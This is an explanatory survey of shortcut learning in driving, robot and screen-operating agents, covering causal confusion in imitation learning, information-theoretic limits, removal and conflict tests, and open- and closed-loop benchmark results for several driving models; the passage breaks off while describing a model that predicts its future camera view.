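# Shortcut learning in driving, robot and computer-interface agents

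## What a shortcut is, why training produces one, and how to test for it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns a decision rule that works on its training and test data but depends on an incidental regularity in those data, so the rule fails when the regularity no longer holds. The problem affects models that label images or text, as well as agents that steer a car, move a robot arm or click through a web page. These agents receive several kinds of input at once and can score well while making little use of the one their task depends on.

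*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new samples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set (out-of-distribution data). The intended solution works in all three cases. A rule that fits the training data but fails on new samples from the same source is overfitted, and most conceivable rules fail even on the training data.

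"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network labelled new images of the same kind well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original images: the shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, however large the set is.

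Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations about it. In their medical example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did poorly on scans from new hospitals. This was because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

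### Three kinds of agent and their inputs

An input channel is one source of information that an agent receives. A driving model usually predicts the next action from current and past camera images and the car's own past actions. *Vega* (2026) describes this setup and adds a written instruction from the user. Many driving models also receive the ego state, which is the car's speed, acceleration and recent path, as numbers or text.

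Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and text and output movements. Some driving models have the same design. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text processes the camera view and the instruction. Either that model or a separate network, called an action expert, then turns the result into motion. Many systems also take the positions of the robot's joints as input. This design is appealing because the robot should inherit an understanding of language from the pretrained model.

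Interface agents, also called GUI agents, operate software by clicking, typing and scrolling. They may read a screenshot, the structure (a text description of the screen that the software supplies alongside the pixels), or both. For a web page, the structure is the document object model (DOM). Operating systems provide an accessibility tree, built for screen readers. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) finds all three approaches in current use. It also notes that accessibility trees are more complete on some platforms than others, and that one well-known agent cut them off at a fixed length.

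In all three kinds of agent, the input channels carry some of the same information. A kitchen scene gives clues about the instruction. A car's speed gives clues about the road ahead, because the driver has already slowed for whatever was there. The page code repeats the words on the screen. This overlap is useful when one source fails, but it also means that a task score doesn't show which source an answer came from. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which an agent that copies a value from the page structure without checking the screen is right only as long as the two agree.

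### Imitation learning and causal confusion

Robots and driving models often learn by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of this, engineers record what an expert observed and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. Training rewards a correct prediction regardless of which part of the observation the network used.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an early account of what goes wrong, using a thought experiment with two copies of a driving network. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the masked version drives properly on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the unmasked version has learned to brake when the light is on. That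 rule fits the recordings very well, but when the network controls the car, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts braking.

The network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, or causal confusion. It arises because the agent's previous action affects what it observes now and also tends to resemble the expert's next action. Traces of the previous action in the observation therefore correlate with the correct next action without causing it. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the expert was driving in those too, and the correlation breaks only once the network starts choosing the actions.

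In shortcut learning, giving an agent more information can make it behave worse. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the picture. In Pong, the network with the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the network without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who compared two driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that were identical except that one received the car's past path. That model had a lower prediction error on recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). When it drove, however, its distance score was about half that of the other model (144.92 against 268.95), and it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against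 1.30). It also averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), but that difference is much less certain because the larger figure has a spread of 5.72.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the cause to the expert's previous action. They describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The recorded actions are brake, brake, brake, then throttle, throttle, throttle. A policy that repeats the last action is right at all but one step, yet it is useless in a car because it never pulls away. They expect this "copycat" behaviour wherever expert actions change slowly and a network can work out the last action from recent observations. Two successive video frames are often enough.

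To check, they trained networks on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks and measured how well past actions alone predicted the next one. If the networks were copying past actions, their actions should be more predictable than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. For a simulated hopping robot, the error in predicting the next action was 0.0011 for the trained network and 0.0086 for the expert. Some networks trained to run a simulated cheetah never started to move. Networks whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to perform worse.

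As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network on random subsets of the inputs, then choose a subset in one of two ways. They either let the network act with different subsets and keep the one that gets the most reward, or ask an expert to label situations where predictions from different subsets differ most. This worked within tens of trial episodes on two simple control tasks. The method depends on a representation that separates causes from incidental features, and they had tested it only in simplified settings, not in realistic driving. Wen and colleagues' remedy needs no trial runs. They add a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. They target only information that the previous action does not share with the next one, because removing everything about the previous action would also remove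 much of what is needed to predict the next.

### Why ignoring a channel can cost so little

Information theory puts a price on an ignored channel. Let *a* be the expert's action, *x* the channel in question and *r* everything else the agent receives, and let all three be discrete, so that each takes one of a finite list of values. The entropy H(a | r) measures in bits how uncertain the action remains once *r* is known. A model that predicts actions as probabilities, under the usual logarithmic loss, cannot get its average loss below H(a | r) if it uses *r* alone. With *x* as well, the floor drops to H(a | r, x). The difference between the floors is the most that training can gain from the channel. It is the conditional mutual information, and it expands in two ways:

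I(a; x | r) = H(a | r) − H(a | r, x) = H(x | r) − H(x | r, a)

Discrete entropies are never negative, so leaving out the subtracted terms can only make the right-hand sides larger. Hence

I(a; x | r) ≤ min{ H(x | r), H(a | r) }

A channel adds little if the other inputs already give away its content, and it also adds little if they already settle the action.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain why robots neglect instructions using H(x | r), the entropy of the instruction *x* given the camera image *r*. Each recorded demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, and similar frames rarely appear with different instructions, so a policy can usually infer the instruction from the image. They note that if a drawer is in view, the instruction is very likely to open or close it. If the drawer is already open, that largely settles which. They assume that H(x | r) is at most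 some small number ε, so the best policy without language has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy with it. This result motivates their remedy, which is to train the action expert on images before introducing language.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose one kitchen scene appears in the training data with "put the cup on the shelf" 95% of the time and "put the cup in the sink" the other 5%. The uncertainty about the instruction, given the scene, is

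0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

If the instructions were split evenly between the shelf and the sink, each would carry 1 bit of information about where to go. With 95% of them naming the shelf, each carries less than a third of that on average. A robot that always heads for the shelf completes 95% of these tasks and will do the same on any test set with the same mixture. It completes none if every test instruction names the sink.

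For driving, the useful limit is the other one, H(a | r). Here *x* is the camera image and *r* is the ego state. The image can't be predicted from the ego state, so H(x | r) is too large to be a useful limit. But a car's speed and recent path nearly determine what it will do in the next fraction of a second. Suppose, as another invented example, that a driver choosing between brake and throttle repeats the previous choice in 99% of time steps, whichever it was. Then H(a | r) is at most about 0.08 bits, and even a perfect view of every pedestrian and traffic light cannot lower the average loss by more than that.

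The calculation averages over the data and counts each moment equally, but the 1% of steps in which the driver changes pedals include the ones that prevent a crash, so a tiny loss in bits can make driving much less safe. Real steering and braking are also continuous quantities, for which entropy can be negative. The limit set by a discrete instruction still holds, but the limit set by the action requires rounding the actions to a fixed precision, and its value depends on the rounding.

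More importantly, even if using the words in the kitchen example brings only a small gain, a model that uses them ends with a lower loss than one that does not, so the inequality alone cannot show that training will discard them. Xu and colleagues argue that it will because the policy without language is simpler and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, tends to find simpler policies. That is plausible, and Geirhos and colleagues make the related observation that a standard classification loss makes a network likely to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. They also list architecture, training data and optimisation as influences on which solution is easy to learn. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

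Gerigk and colleagues have evidence that whether a model learns a shortcut does not depend on the training data alone. They trained several robot VLAs on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so a model could identify the task from the angle. SmolVLA, a small model, showed no shortcut behaviour. When they replaced its vision-language component with PaliGemma, the resulting model was the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. Qwen2.5-VL, a component with better general benchmark scores, did not protect against the shortcut either. A shortcut is easy to learn when different inputs carry the same information, but researchers have to test whether a given model has learned it.

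### Shortcuts, failed perception and reliable cues

A bad action alone is not evidence of a shortcut. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate three reasons why a driving model might run into an obstacle. The model may not have registered the obstacle. It may have registered it, but the part that generates the path may be unable to produce a suitable stop. Or the model may have the information and be able to produce the stop, but the information has too little influence on the path. They call this influence action authority, meaning how much the action changes when one channel changes and the others stay fixed. Better perception helps in the first case but not in the third.

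They formally define authority by comparing the model's distribution of planned paths for the same scene with and without the hazard, keeping the ego history the same. In practice they use simpler measures, such as how far forward the planned path reaches. They set no absolute threshold, but call authority insufficient when the change is small compared with the change produced by a channel known to matter and the plan still touches the obstacle. This leaves some room for judgement in cases less clear than a collision.

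Work on interface agents and robots also separates the causes of failure. Zhang and colleagues first show an interface agent the screenshot alone, and their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap, covers only the questions the agent answers correctly from that screenshot. Gerigk and colleagues measure a robot's shortcut rate separately from its failure rate. A robot told to fetch one bowl has taken the shortcut if it reaches instead for the bowl that matches the camera angle, while reaching for the right bowl and dropping it counts only as a failure.

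It is harder to tell a shortcut from the sensible use of a good cue. Speed readings are generally accurate, and an agent needs to know its speed to plan a stop. Page code usually describes the page correctly. An engineer could fairly object that an agent relying on its most dependable source is doing what any sound estimator does, and that researchers who give it a false speed or altered code are faulting it for trusting a source that is normally reliable.

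Some of the evidence supports the objection. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) asked vision-language models to judge a car's current speed class and its future speed from driving footage. When the prompt included a correct speed value, using it was plainly reasonable. It improved every model on the current-speed question, which it answers directly, and all but one on the future-speed question, which it only helps to answer.

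The researchers then replaced the correct value with one from a wrong speed class, and performance on both questions fell below random guessing. Copying would produce this result for current speed, because a model that repeats a false value is always wrong, while a random guess is sometimes right. The models could still have checked the value against the footage, but they did not reliably do so.

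Sensible reliance and blind reliance produce the same behaviour while the channels agree, so the fault shows only when they disagree. Such disagreements also occur outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a human re-annotation of Android screens in which 10.6% of the entries in the structure had no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens contained at least one such entry. They also collected 225 mismatches from 38 live websites without editing anything, including clocks and price tickers that had changed within seconds of the software capturing the code. We can't tell from these cases how often an agent would encounter a mismatch in a day's work.

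A driving agent's current speed can be a legitimate input to one calculation and a shortcut in another. It is legitimate for estimating stopping distance, because the relation between the two is physical and holds everywhere. It is a shortcut when a model plans to continue at its current speed, because this relies on the correlation between a steady speed and a clear road. That correlation exists because human drivers slow down when the road isn't clear, so it doesn't help when a stationary car is in the lane and nobody has braked yet.

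The objection still partly holds, because someone has to decide which channel is right when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues' rule is to treat what a person would read on the screen as the truth. Hardly anyone would disagree with this for a stale clock, but the rule is closer to a convention when a button's hidden label, written for blind users, differs from its visible text.

### Four tests and what each leaves open

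Geirhos and colleagues, adapting a rule of thumb from animal psychology, advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. Four kinds of test help apply this rule to agents.

In a removal test, researchers delete or blank one channel and measure how much the behaviour changes. Cercola and colleagues did this on 120 driving clips. They ran the same moment with everything in place, then with the cameras blanked, the ego history removed, the turning rate removed or the model's written reasoning swapped, and measured how far the planned path moved. They recorded movement along the road separately from movement across it, which is useful because a model may use its cameras to steer but not to brake.

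A black image is out-of-distribution, so a network that has never received one may respond erratically, and a large change in its output is then weak evidence about how it uses ordinary images. There is often no agreed right answer either. Geirhos and colleagues ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution, and it is not obvious what a car at speed should do when every camera goes dark. A small change is also ambiguous, because an agent that uses two channels carrying the same fact may still behave normally when it loses one of them.

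One gentler variant, used in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is to disturb the images in several controlled ways, from degrading the camera channel to altering the structure of the scene. Another is to train a separate model without the channel, as researchers did when they built a system that answered questions about films without receiving the film. Because this model is trained without the channel, its absence at test time is nothing new. If the model succeeds, the benchmark can be solved without the channel, but the full model may not solve it that way.

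In a **conflict test**, researchers make two channels disagree and record which one the agent follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe an earlier version from image recognition, which uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For robots, Gerigk and colleagues train on task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B, then test task A with cue B and task B with cue A. Every input is familiar and only the pairing is new, which avoids much of the trouble with black images. Wrong answers also indicate which channel the agent followed.

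A conflict test cannot show how often such conflicts arise in use, and an artificial conflict may be unlike any real one. Zhang and colleagues checked for such a difference by comparing their edited page code with the 225 natural mismatches on five measures of how far two strings differ. On each measure, at least 93% of the edits fell within the range that covers the middle 90% of natural cases. An agent that ignores a channel during a conflict may still use it at other times. For example, it may read the screen well when there is no code, so the test also needs a run with each channel alone.

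A decoder is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they contain a given fact. If a model plans a path into an obstacle, a decoder can rule out the explanation that the model never detected it. Cercola and colleagues trained one on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for the obstacle, so that it could not succeed by recognising the location. The decoder told the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly, but the model's plans at close range still ran into the obstacle.

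The decoder is added to the model, so its success shows that a fact is available but not that the rest of the model uses it. Its failure is weak evidence that the fact is absent, because a simple classifier can miss a fact that the model stores in a more complicated form. Without matched scenes, the decoder may also learn a shortcut of its own.

An open-loop evaluation compares the agent's predicted actions with a recording. In a closed-loop evaluation, the agent acts, and its next observation depends on what it did. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused agents as having low open-loop loss but poor closed-loop performance. The simplest case is the copycat at the green light, which repeats its previous action. It gets only one step of many wrong on the recording, but in a closed-loop evaluation the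 car never moves.

Recordings also contain few of the situations that matter most, because human drivers seldom get into a position where they must brake hard for something stationary in their lane. Cercola and colleagues selected 273 logged states with a stationary object ahead. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the curb, and none required braking. The model's planned paths overlapped an object in 2.5% of samples from these states, compared with more than half in simulated scenes with an obstacle placed in the lane. Those scenes were still open-loop, so part of the remedy is to build the missing situations. In closed-loop tests, the model can also correct an error as it drives, or its errors can compound.

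A closed-loop test does not identify the cause of a failure. A crash may come from a shortcut, poor perception, clumsy control or a simulated car that looks unlike a real one. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran each simulated encounter alongside a control without the hazard. This comparison links the extra collisions to the obstacle but does not explain why the model hit it. The choice of test can even change how important an input appears. He and colleagues found that driving models' dependence on vision followed different patterns in open-loop and closed-loop evaluation.

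## Driving models tested with the camera image removed

Many tests of driving models use nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. In the usual open-loop test, a model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. The main score, the L2 error, is the average distance between the two paths in metres. Another score is the share of predicted paths that would hit something nearby.

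In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no images. Its only inputs are the ego state (the car's speed, acceleration and the direction it is facing) and a command to turn or go straight. Its average error was 0.35 m. VAD and UniAD, two far more complex models with cameras facing in all directions, had errors of 0.37 m and 0.46 m when their planners also received the ego state. When the ego state was removed throughout both models, their errors rose to 1.25 m and 1.03 m.

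An earlier network, AD-MLP, matched the best models without using images, but it also received the car's past path. Li and colleagues left out the past path because a human driver had produced it, so it could reveal part of the answer.

### Why ego state scores so well on nuScenes

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. They tested a rule that always does this, and its error was 0.83 m, lower than that of VAD or UniAD without ego state. This fits the information-theory argument in the previous section that the image can add little to the average score when the car's own motion nearly determines its future path.

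Models given ego state also seem to neglect the camera images during training. Li and colleagues built a simple camera planner, BEV-Planner, and trained it only to match the recorded paths. With ego state added, it learned much faster, but its internal bird's-eye map of the scene was active mainly right around the car, and often behind it. Without ego state, the map was active mostly in the area ahead. They suspect that with ego state, the planner didn't need to extract anything from the images.

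Better perception could worsen a model's overall score while reducing its collisions on turns. When Li and colleagues also trained BEV-Planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Because turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

The usual scores also miss some dangerous plans, because a path that runs off the road may stay close to the recorded one and avoid collisions. Li and colleagues counted how often predicted paths crossed the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's paths did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD with ego state, an advantage for the camera models that the L2 error did not show. This measure can also mislead, since a car that never moves rarely leaves the road.

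One possible response is to remove ego state from the planner, and the next section covers models redesigned to plan from the image. But ego state can also enter before the planner, as in the official versions of VAD and UniAD, which use it when they build their bird's-eye view of the scene. This alone cut VAD's error from 1.25 m to 0.72 m.

### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP does well on nuScenes without images, but this doesn't show that a model with cameras ignores them. To test whether one does, Li and colleagues replaced every camera image with a blank one in the official VAD model, with ego state in its planner. Its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, while its planning error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m.

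Even on nuScenes, the camera images had some effect on VAD's plans. Without them, the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, a relative increase of about 64%, and the rate of crossing the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, an increase of about 50%. Both events are rare with or without the images, but they matter most for safety. The paper describes the planning as largely unaffected, which is a fair description only of the error in metres.

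VAD with blank images also did worse than Ego-MLP, which was trained to plan without images, so some of the added error may come from blank images being unlike VAD's training images rather than from the loss of information. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain raised VAD's error to 0.44 or 0.45 m, almost as much as blank images did.

False speed readings had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues gave VAD a speed reading of zero, its error rose to 6.16 m. Halving the speed gave an error of 3.19 m, and raising it by half gave 3.20 m. The error grew almost in proportion to how far the reading was from the true speed, as it would if VAD stretched or shortened its path to match the reading. The images were intact in these tests but did little to correct the plan. Some change in the plan is reasonable when the speed reading changes. The results show that speed strongly controls VAD's plan,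 but not how much more VAD uses speed than vision, because a false reading is a different kind of disturbance from a missing image.

### Input removal in OpenDriveVLA

Driving models built on pretrained language models also depended on ego state. In *OpenDriveVLA*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a model that converts camera images into features for the whole scene, individual road users and the map, then passes these to a language model along with the ego state and a driving command as text. They tested the smallest version, which has half a billion parameters, each time with one input removed. They scored it by two conventions, named after the UniAD and ST-P3 models, which give different absolute errors.

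| Inputs to OpenDriveVLA | Average error, UniAD convention | Average error, ST-P3 convention | Collision rate, UniAD convention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All inputs | 0.68 m | 0.35 m | 0.26% |
| No images | 0.77 m | 0.39 m | 0.29% |
| No driving command | 0.80 m | 0.40 m | 0.33% |
| No history | 1.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.14% |
| No ego state | 1.34 m | 0.75 m | 0.77% |

Removing the images raised the error by 11% to 13%, slightly less than removing the command did. Removing the ego state or the history roughly doubled the error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to over-rely on its ego-state history, which they attribute to the many scenes in which the car only has to continue as before.

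In describing this ablation, Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model for each row, which would test the benchmark, or removed the input from a finished model, which would test that model. Either way, a low error on nuScenes is poor evidence that a model uses its cameras. The whole evaluation was open-loop, which they list as a limitation.

### Disturbing the image in Impromptu VLA

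He and colleagues tested one model, the three-billion-parameter version of Impromptu VLA, in both open-loop and closed-loop driving. Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Impromptu VLA*, had trained it on about 80,000 clips of unusual driving situations, such as unclear road edges and temporary traffic rules, and then on nuScenes. At each step, the model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt containing the ego state and information from the previous six time steps (three seconds).

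He and colleagues changed only the visual input and did not retrain the model. Their changes fall into three families:

- **Channel level:** they replaced the image with random noise or omitted it.
- **Information level:** they reduced the image's resolution by 50%, 75% or 90% and enlarged it again, which left it blurred. They also discarded visual tokens, the units into which the model converts an image, either at random or with FastV, a method that keeps the tokens it ranks as most important.
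- **Structure level:** they shuffled the tokens, the position labels attached to them, or whole blocks of neighbouring tokens.

On nuScenes, none of these conditions made much difference. Removing the image increased the average error the most, from 0.311 m to 0.333 m (7.1%). Even without an image, the model's error was slightly lower than the 0.35 m that Li and colleagues reported for Ego-MLP, which does not receive the past path.

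### A closed-loop test built from near-collisions

He and colleagues ran the closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (*NeuroNCAP*, 2024) built from 14 nuScenes sequences. A neural network learns how a recorded scene looks and generates the camera view from wherever the car goes. The driving model plans a path from that view, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simplified vehicle model moves the car. The cycle then repeats.

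In every scenario, another vehicle is placed so that the car will hit it in about four seconds if it keeps its current speed and steering. The other vehicle is either stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. The go-straight rule that did so well on nuScenes leads to a crash here, so the test breaks the regularity behind the ego-state shortcut. A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

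4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)

where v_i is the speed of impact and v_r is the impact speed if the car had taken no action. A model therefore gets some credit for slowing down before a crash.

Ljungbergh and colleagues first tested UniAD and VAD. Without a correction step that adjusts the planned path to avoid obstacles, UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs and VAD in 92.5%. In the stationary scenarios the rates were 87.8% and 96.2%, even though the models detected the parked vehicle at least 97% of the time when it was 5 to 15 metres away. A simple rule that used the same detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead crashed in only 9.6% and 6.0% of stationary scenarios. The detections were therefore good enough to prevent most of the stationary crashes, although the rule crashed in every frontal and side scenario.

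Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between these scenarios and the training data, but they did not test whether ego state was responsible. Whatever the cause, information about the obstacle had too little influence on driving actions. Cercola and colleagues later found the same fault in a newer model, Alpamayo-1.5.

In He and colleagues' tests, removing the image from Impromptu VLA reduced its NeuroNCAP score from 1.555 to 1.328, a fall of 14.6%. Blurring it heavily had a larger effect. A selection of their results shows how differently the two kinds of evaluation responded:

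| Visual input to Impromptu VLA | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal image | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution reduced by 50% | 0.316 m | 1.473 | 78.0% |
| Resolution reduced by 75% | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
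| 50% of tokens discarded by FastV | 0.318 m | 1.284 | 79.0% |
| 90% of tokens discarded by FastV | 0.329 m | 1.456 | 75.5% |
| Position labels shuffled | 0.317 m | 1.310 | 81.4% |
| Blocks shuffled (block-8) | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

He and colleagues also examined one run with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. With the normal image, the model began to slow down. Without an image, it continued close to the path the human driver had taken in the original recording, before the obstacle was added. It still slowed when they shuffled all its visual tokens, and slowed less strongly when they discarded 75% of them at random. This is only one moment in one run, but it shows that the image can make this model brake, so the model does not rely entirely on ego state.

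### How much the closed-loop result supports

He and colleagues conclude that closed-loop safety depends more on vision than open-loop prediction does. This is plausible, and *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) notes more generally that open-loop tests miss the cascading effects of a model's decisions. But the percentages support the conclusion less than they appear to. A 7.1% rise in a distance and a 14.6% fall in a safety score are changes in different quantities. Removing the image also raised the collision rate, another closed-loop measure, by only 3.5% in relative terms (from 76.6% to 79.3%), which is less than the open-loop change.

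The two evaluations differ in their scenes as well as in whether the model controls the car. nuScenes consists mainly of ordinary driving, while every NeuroNCAP scenario leads towards a crash. Either difference could explain a larger effect of vision. To separate them, researchers would need to run open-loop tests on the NeuroNCAP scenarios or closed-loop tests on ordinary driving. Cercola and colleagues' open-loop results were far worse in constructed scenes than in recorded ones, which suggests that the choice of scene matters a good deal.

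The result is harder to interpret because Impromptu VLA crashed in most scenarios even with a normal image. It avoided a collision in 23.4% of scenarios with the image and 20.7% without it, so most of its successes may not have depended on seeing the other vehicle. The model may also have succeeded in different scenarios in the two conditions, in which case the image could have prevented some crashes and contributed to others. The scoring formula implies that only about half of the drop in score came from additional collisions. The rest came from harder impacts, which fits the example in which the model slowed down only when it had an image.

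It is also unclear how much of the change is noise. He and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times and report averages without confidence intervals or any other measure of spread. Runs of the same scenario share a road and a basic layout and differ only in small random shifts to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed, so they provide much less information than 30 separate traffic situations would.

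Another reason for caution is that Chi and colleagues reported a score of 2.15 and a collision rate of 65.5% for their three-billion-parameter model, while He and colleagues reported 1.555 and 76.6% before any disturbance. He and colleagues used a stricter rule, giving zero to any run in which the car left the drivable area, but this happened in only 1.5% of runs and could have lowered the average by at most 0.075. The remaining gap between the two groups' baseline scores is more than twice the effect of removing the image. The open-loop results are much closer, at 0.30 m and 0.311 m. A difference in set-up that affected both of He and colleagues' conditions equally would not invalidate their comparison, but the gap shows how sensitive the closed-loop score is to something other than vision.

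Some disturbances had effects that a loss of visual information does not easily explain. Discarding half the tokens with FastV reduced the score by 17.4%, while discarding 90% reduced it by only 6.4%. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the score by 8.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene may have seemed more complex and made the model drive more cautiously, but they did not test this. Random variation is another possibility.

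Reducing the image resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than twice the 14.6% drop from removing the image, although a blurred image contains more information than no image. The blur probably caused the model to make errors. That would still mean the model was using the image, but the 31.5% drop would measure the harm done by the blur, so it would not show how much a clear image helps. The 14.6% drop is also ambiguous, because a prompt without an image is unlike the model's training data.

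He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. Their open-loop finding is convincing when combined with the results for VAD and OpenDriveVLA, because three quite different models lost little accuracy on nuScenes without images. The closed-loop finding is weaker, giving some evidence that Impromptu VLA uses its camera to slow down but not a reliable estimate of how much its safety depends on doing so.

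### What DriveAction removes

In *DriveAction*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a similar result from a benchmark of 16,185 questions about 2,610 driving scenarios, drawn from vehicles in 148 Chinese cities. They tested whether twelve general-purpose vision-language models could choose the right driving action. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points without "vision input", by 4.1 points without "language input" and by 8.0 points without either. When they ran the test three times with two of the models, the standard deviations were generally below 0.3 points, so drops of this size are unlikely to be random variation between runs.

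However, Hao and colleagues kept the camera images in their condition without vision. Their benchmark breaks each decision into supporting questions about what is in the scene and what it means for the driver. In the full test, the prompt includes these questions with their correct answers. The condition without vision omits the answered questions about the scene but keeps three camera frames, the navigation instruction and the vehicle speeds. In one example, the omitted text stated that construction had closed the lane ahead and that the lane to the right was clear.

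The small drop therefore does not support the claim that driving models make little use of their images. It may instead indicate that the models missed or misread some of what was visible, because a correct description of the scene improved their answers even though the frames already showed it. In Hao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 without the supporting answers tended to stay in its lane, sometimes overlooking a construction zone. This resembles the habit of continuing as before, which scores well on nuScenes, but a model that had failed to recognise the construction would make the same choice.

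## Driving models redesigned to plan from the image

Training puts little pressure on a planner to learn from its cameras when it has easy access to ego state, as Li and colleagues found on nuScenes. Three groups have tried to fix this by training redesigned models rather than adding guidance to a finished model. One design keeps ego state out of the part that produces the path, another processes scene features and ego state in separate branches, and the third adds visual guidance before planning.

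All three designs score better than the models they build on, but the improvement could come from better use of ego state. A direct check would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in the redesign and run two conflict tests on both. If the redesign works, the new model's path should move more than the old one's when only the image is changed, and less when only the ego state is falsified. None of the groups ran this comparison in full.

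### Why the training loss gives the image little weight

Park and Shim (2026), in *Grounding Driving VLA via Inverse Kinematics*, call the neglect of camera images "blind planning" and trace it to the training loss. They write the recorded path *T* as

T = T₀(E, C) + I · Δ(V, E, C) + ξ

Here *E* is the ego state, *C* the driving command and *V* the current image features. T₀ is the path predicted from the ego state and command alone, Δ is a correction that depends on the image, and ξ is noise. *I* is 1 in scenes that need the correction and 0 otherwise. If a fraction ε of scenes need the correction, the average loss is (1 − ε)L₀ + εL₁, where L₀ is the loss in scenes that don't need it and L₁ the loss in scenes that do.

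In ordinary scenes, for a given ego state and command, the squared error splits into three parts:

L₀ = ‖T₀ − f̄‖² + E‖f̃‖² + E‖ξ‖²

f̄ is the model's average prediction for that ego state and command, and f̃ is the part of its prediction that varies with the image. The right path does not depend on the image in these scenes, so any such variation adds to the loss. It can reduce the loss only in the smaller group of scenes.

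Park and Shim's derivation explains why the reward for learning to use the image is weak, but it does not support their conclusion that blind planning is the optimal solution for this loss. As with the earlier information-theory argument, a model that uses the image only where it is needed still reaches a lower loss than one that ignores it.

To estimate ε, they projected each car's path three seconds ahead from its current speed and turning rate, then compared it with the recorded path. The average gap was at least 5 m in 9.8% of nuScenes validation scenes, at least 2.14 m in 30% and at least 1 m in 58.4%, so ε depends heavily on the chosen threshold. A large gap doesn't prove that the driver reacted to something visible, because the command or the car's acceleration may also predict the change.

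### Predicting the future view before the path

In robotics, inverse kinematics means working out which joint angles will bring an arm's hand to a chosen position. Park and Shim borrow the term loosely. Their model works out a path from two views, one from where the car is now and one from where it will be. Since the future view doesn't exist yet, the model first has to predict it:

1. An image encoder turns the pictures from three front-facing cameras into features.
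2. A language model with half a billion parameters receives these features along with the ego state, the path of the past two seconds and the driving command. It predicts the features of the view three seconds later.
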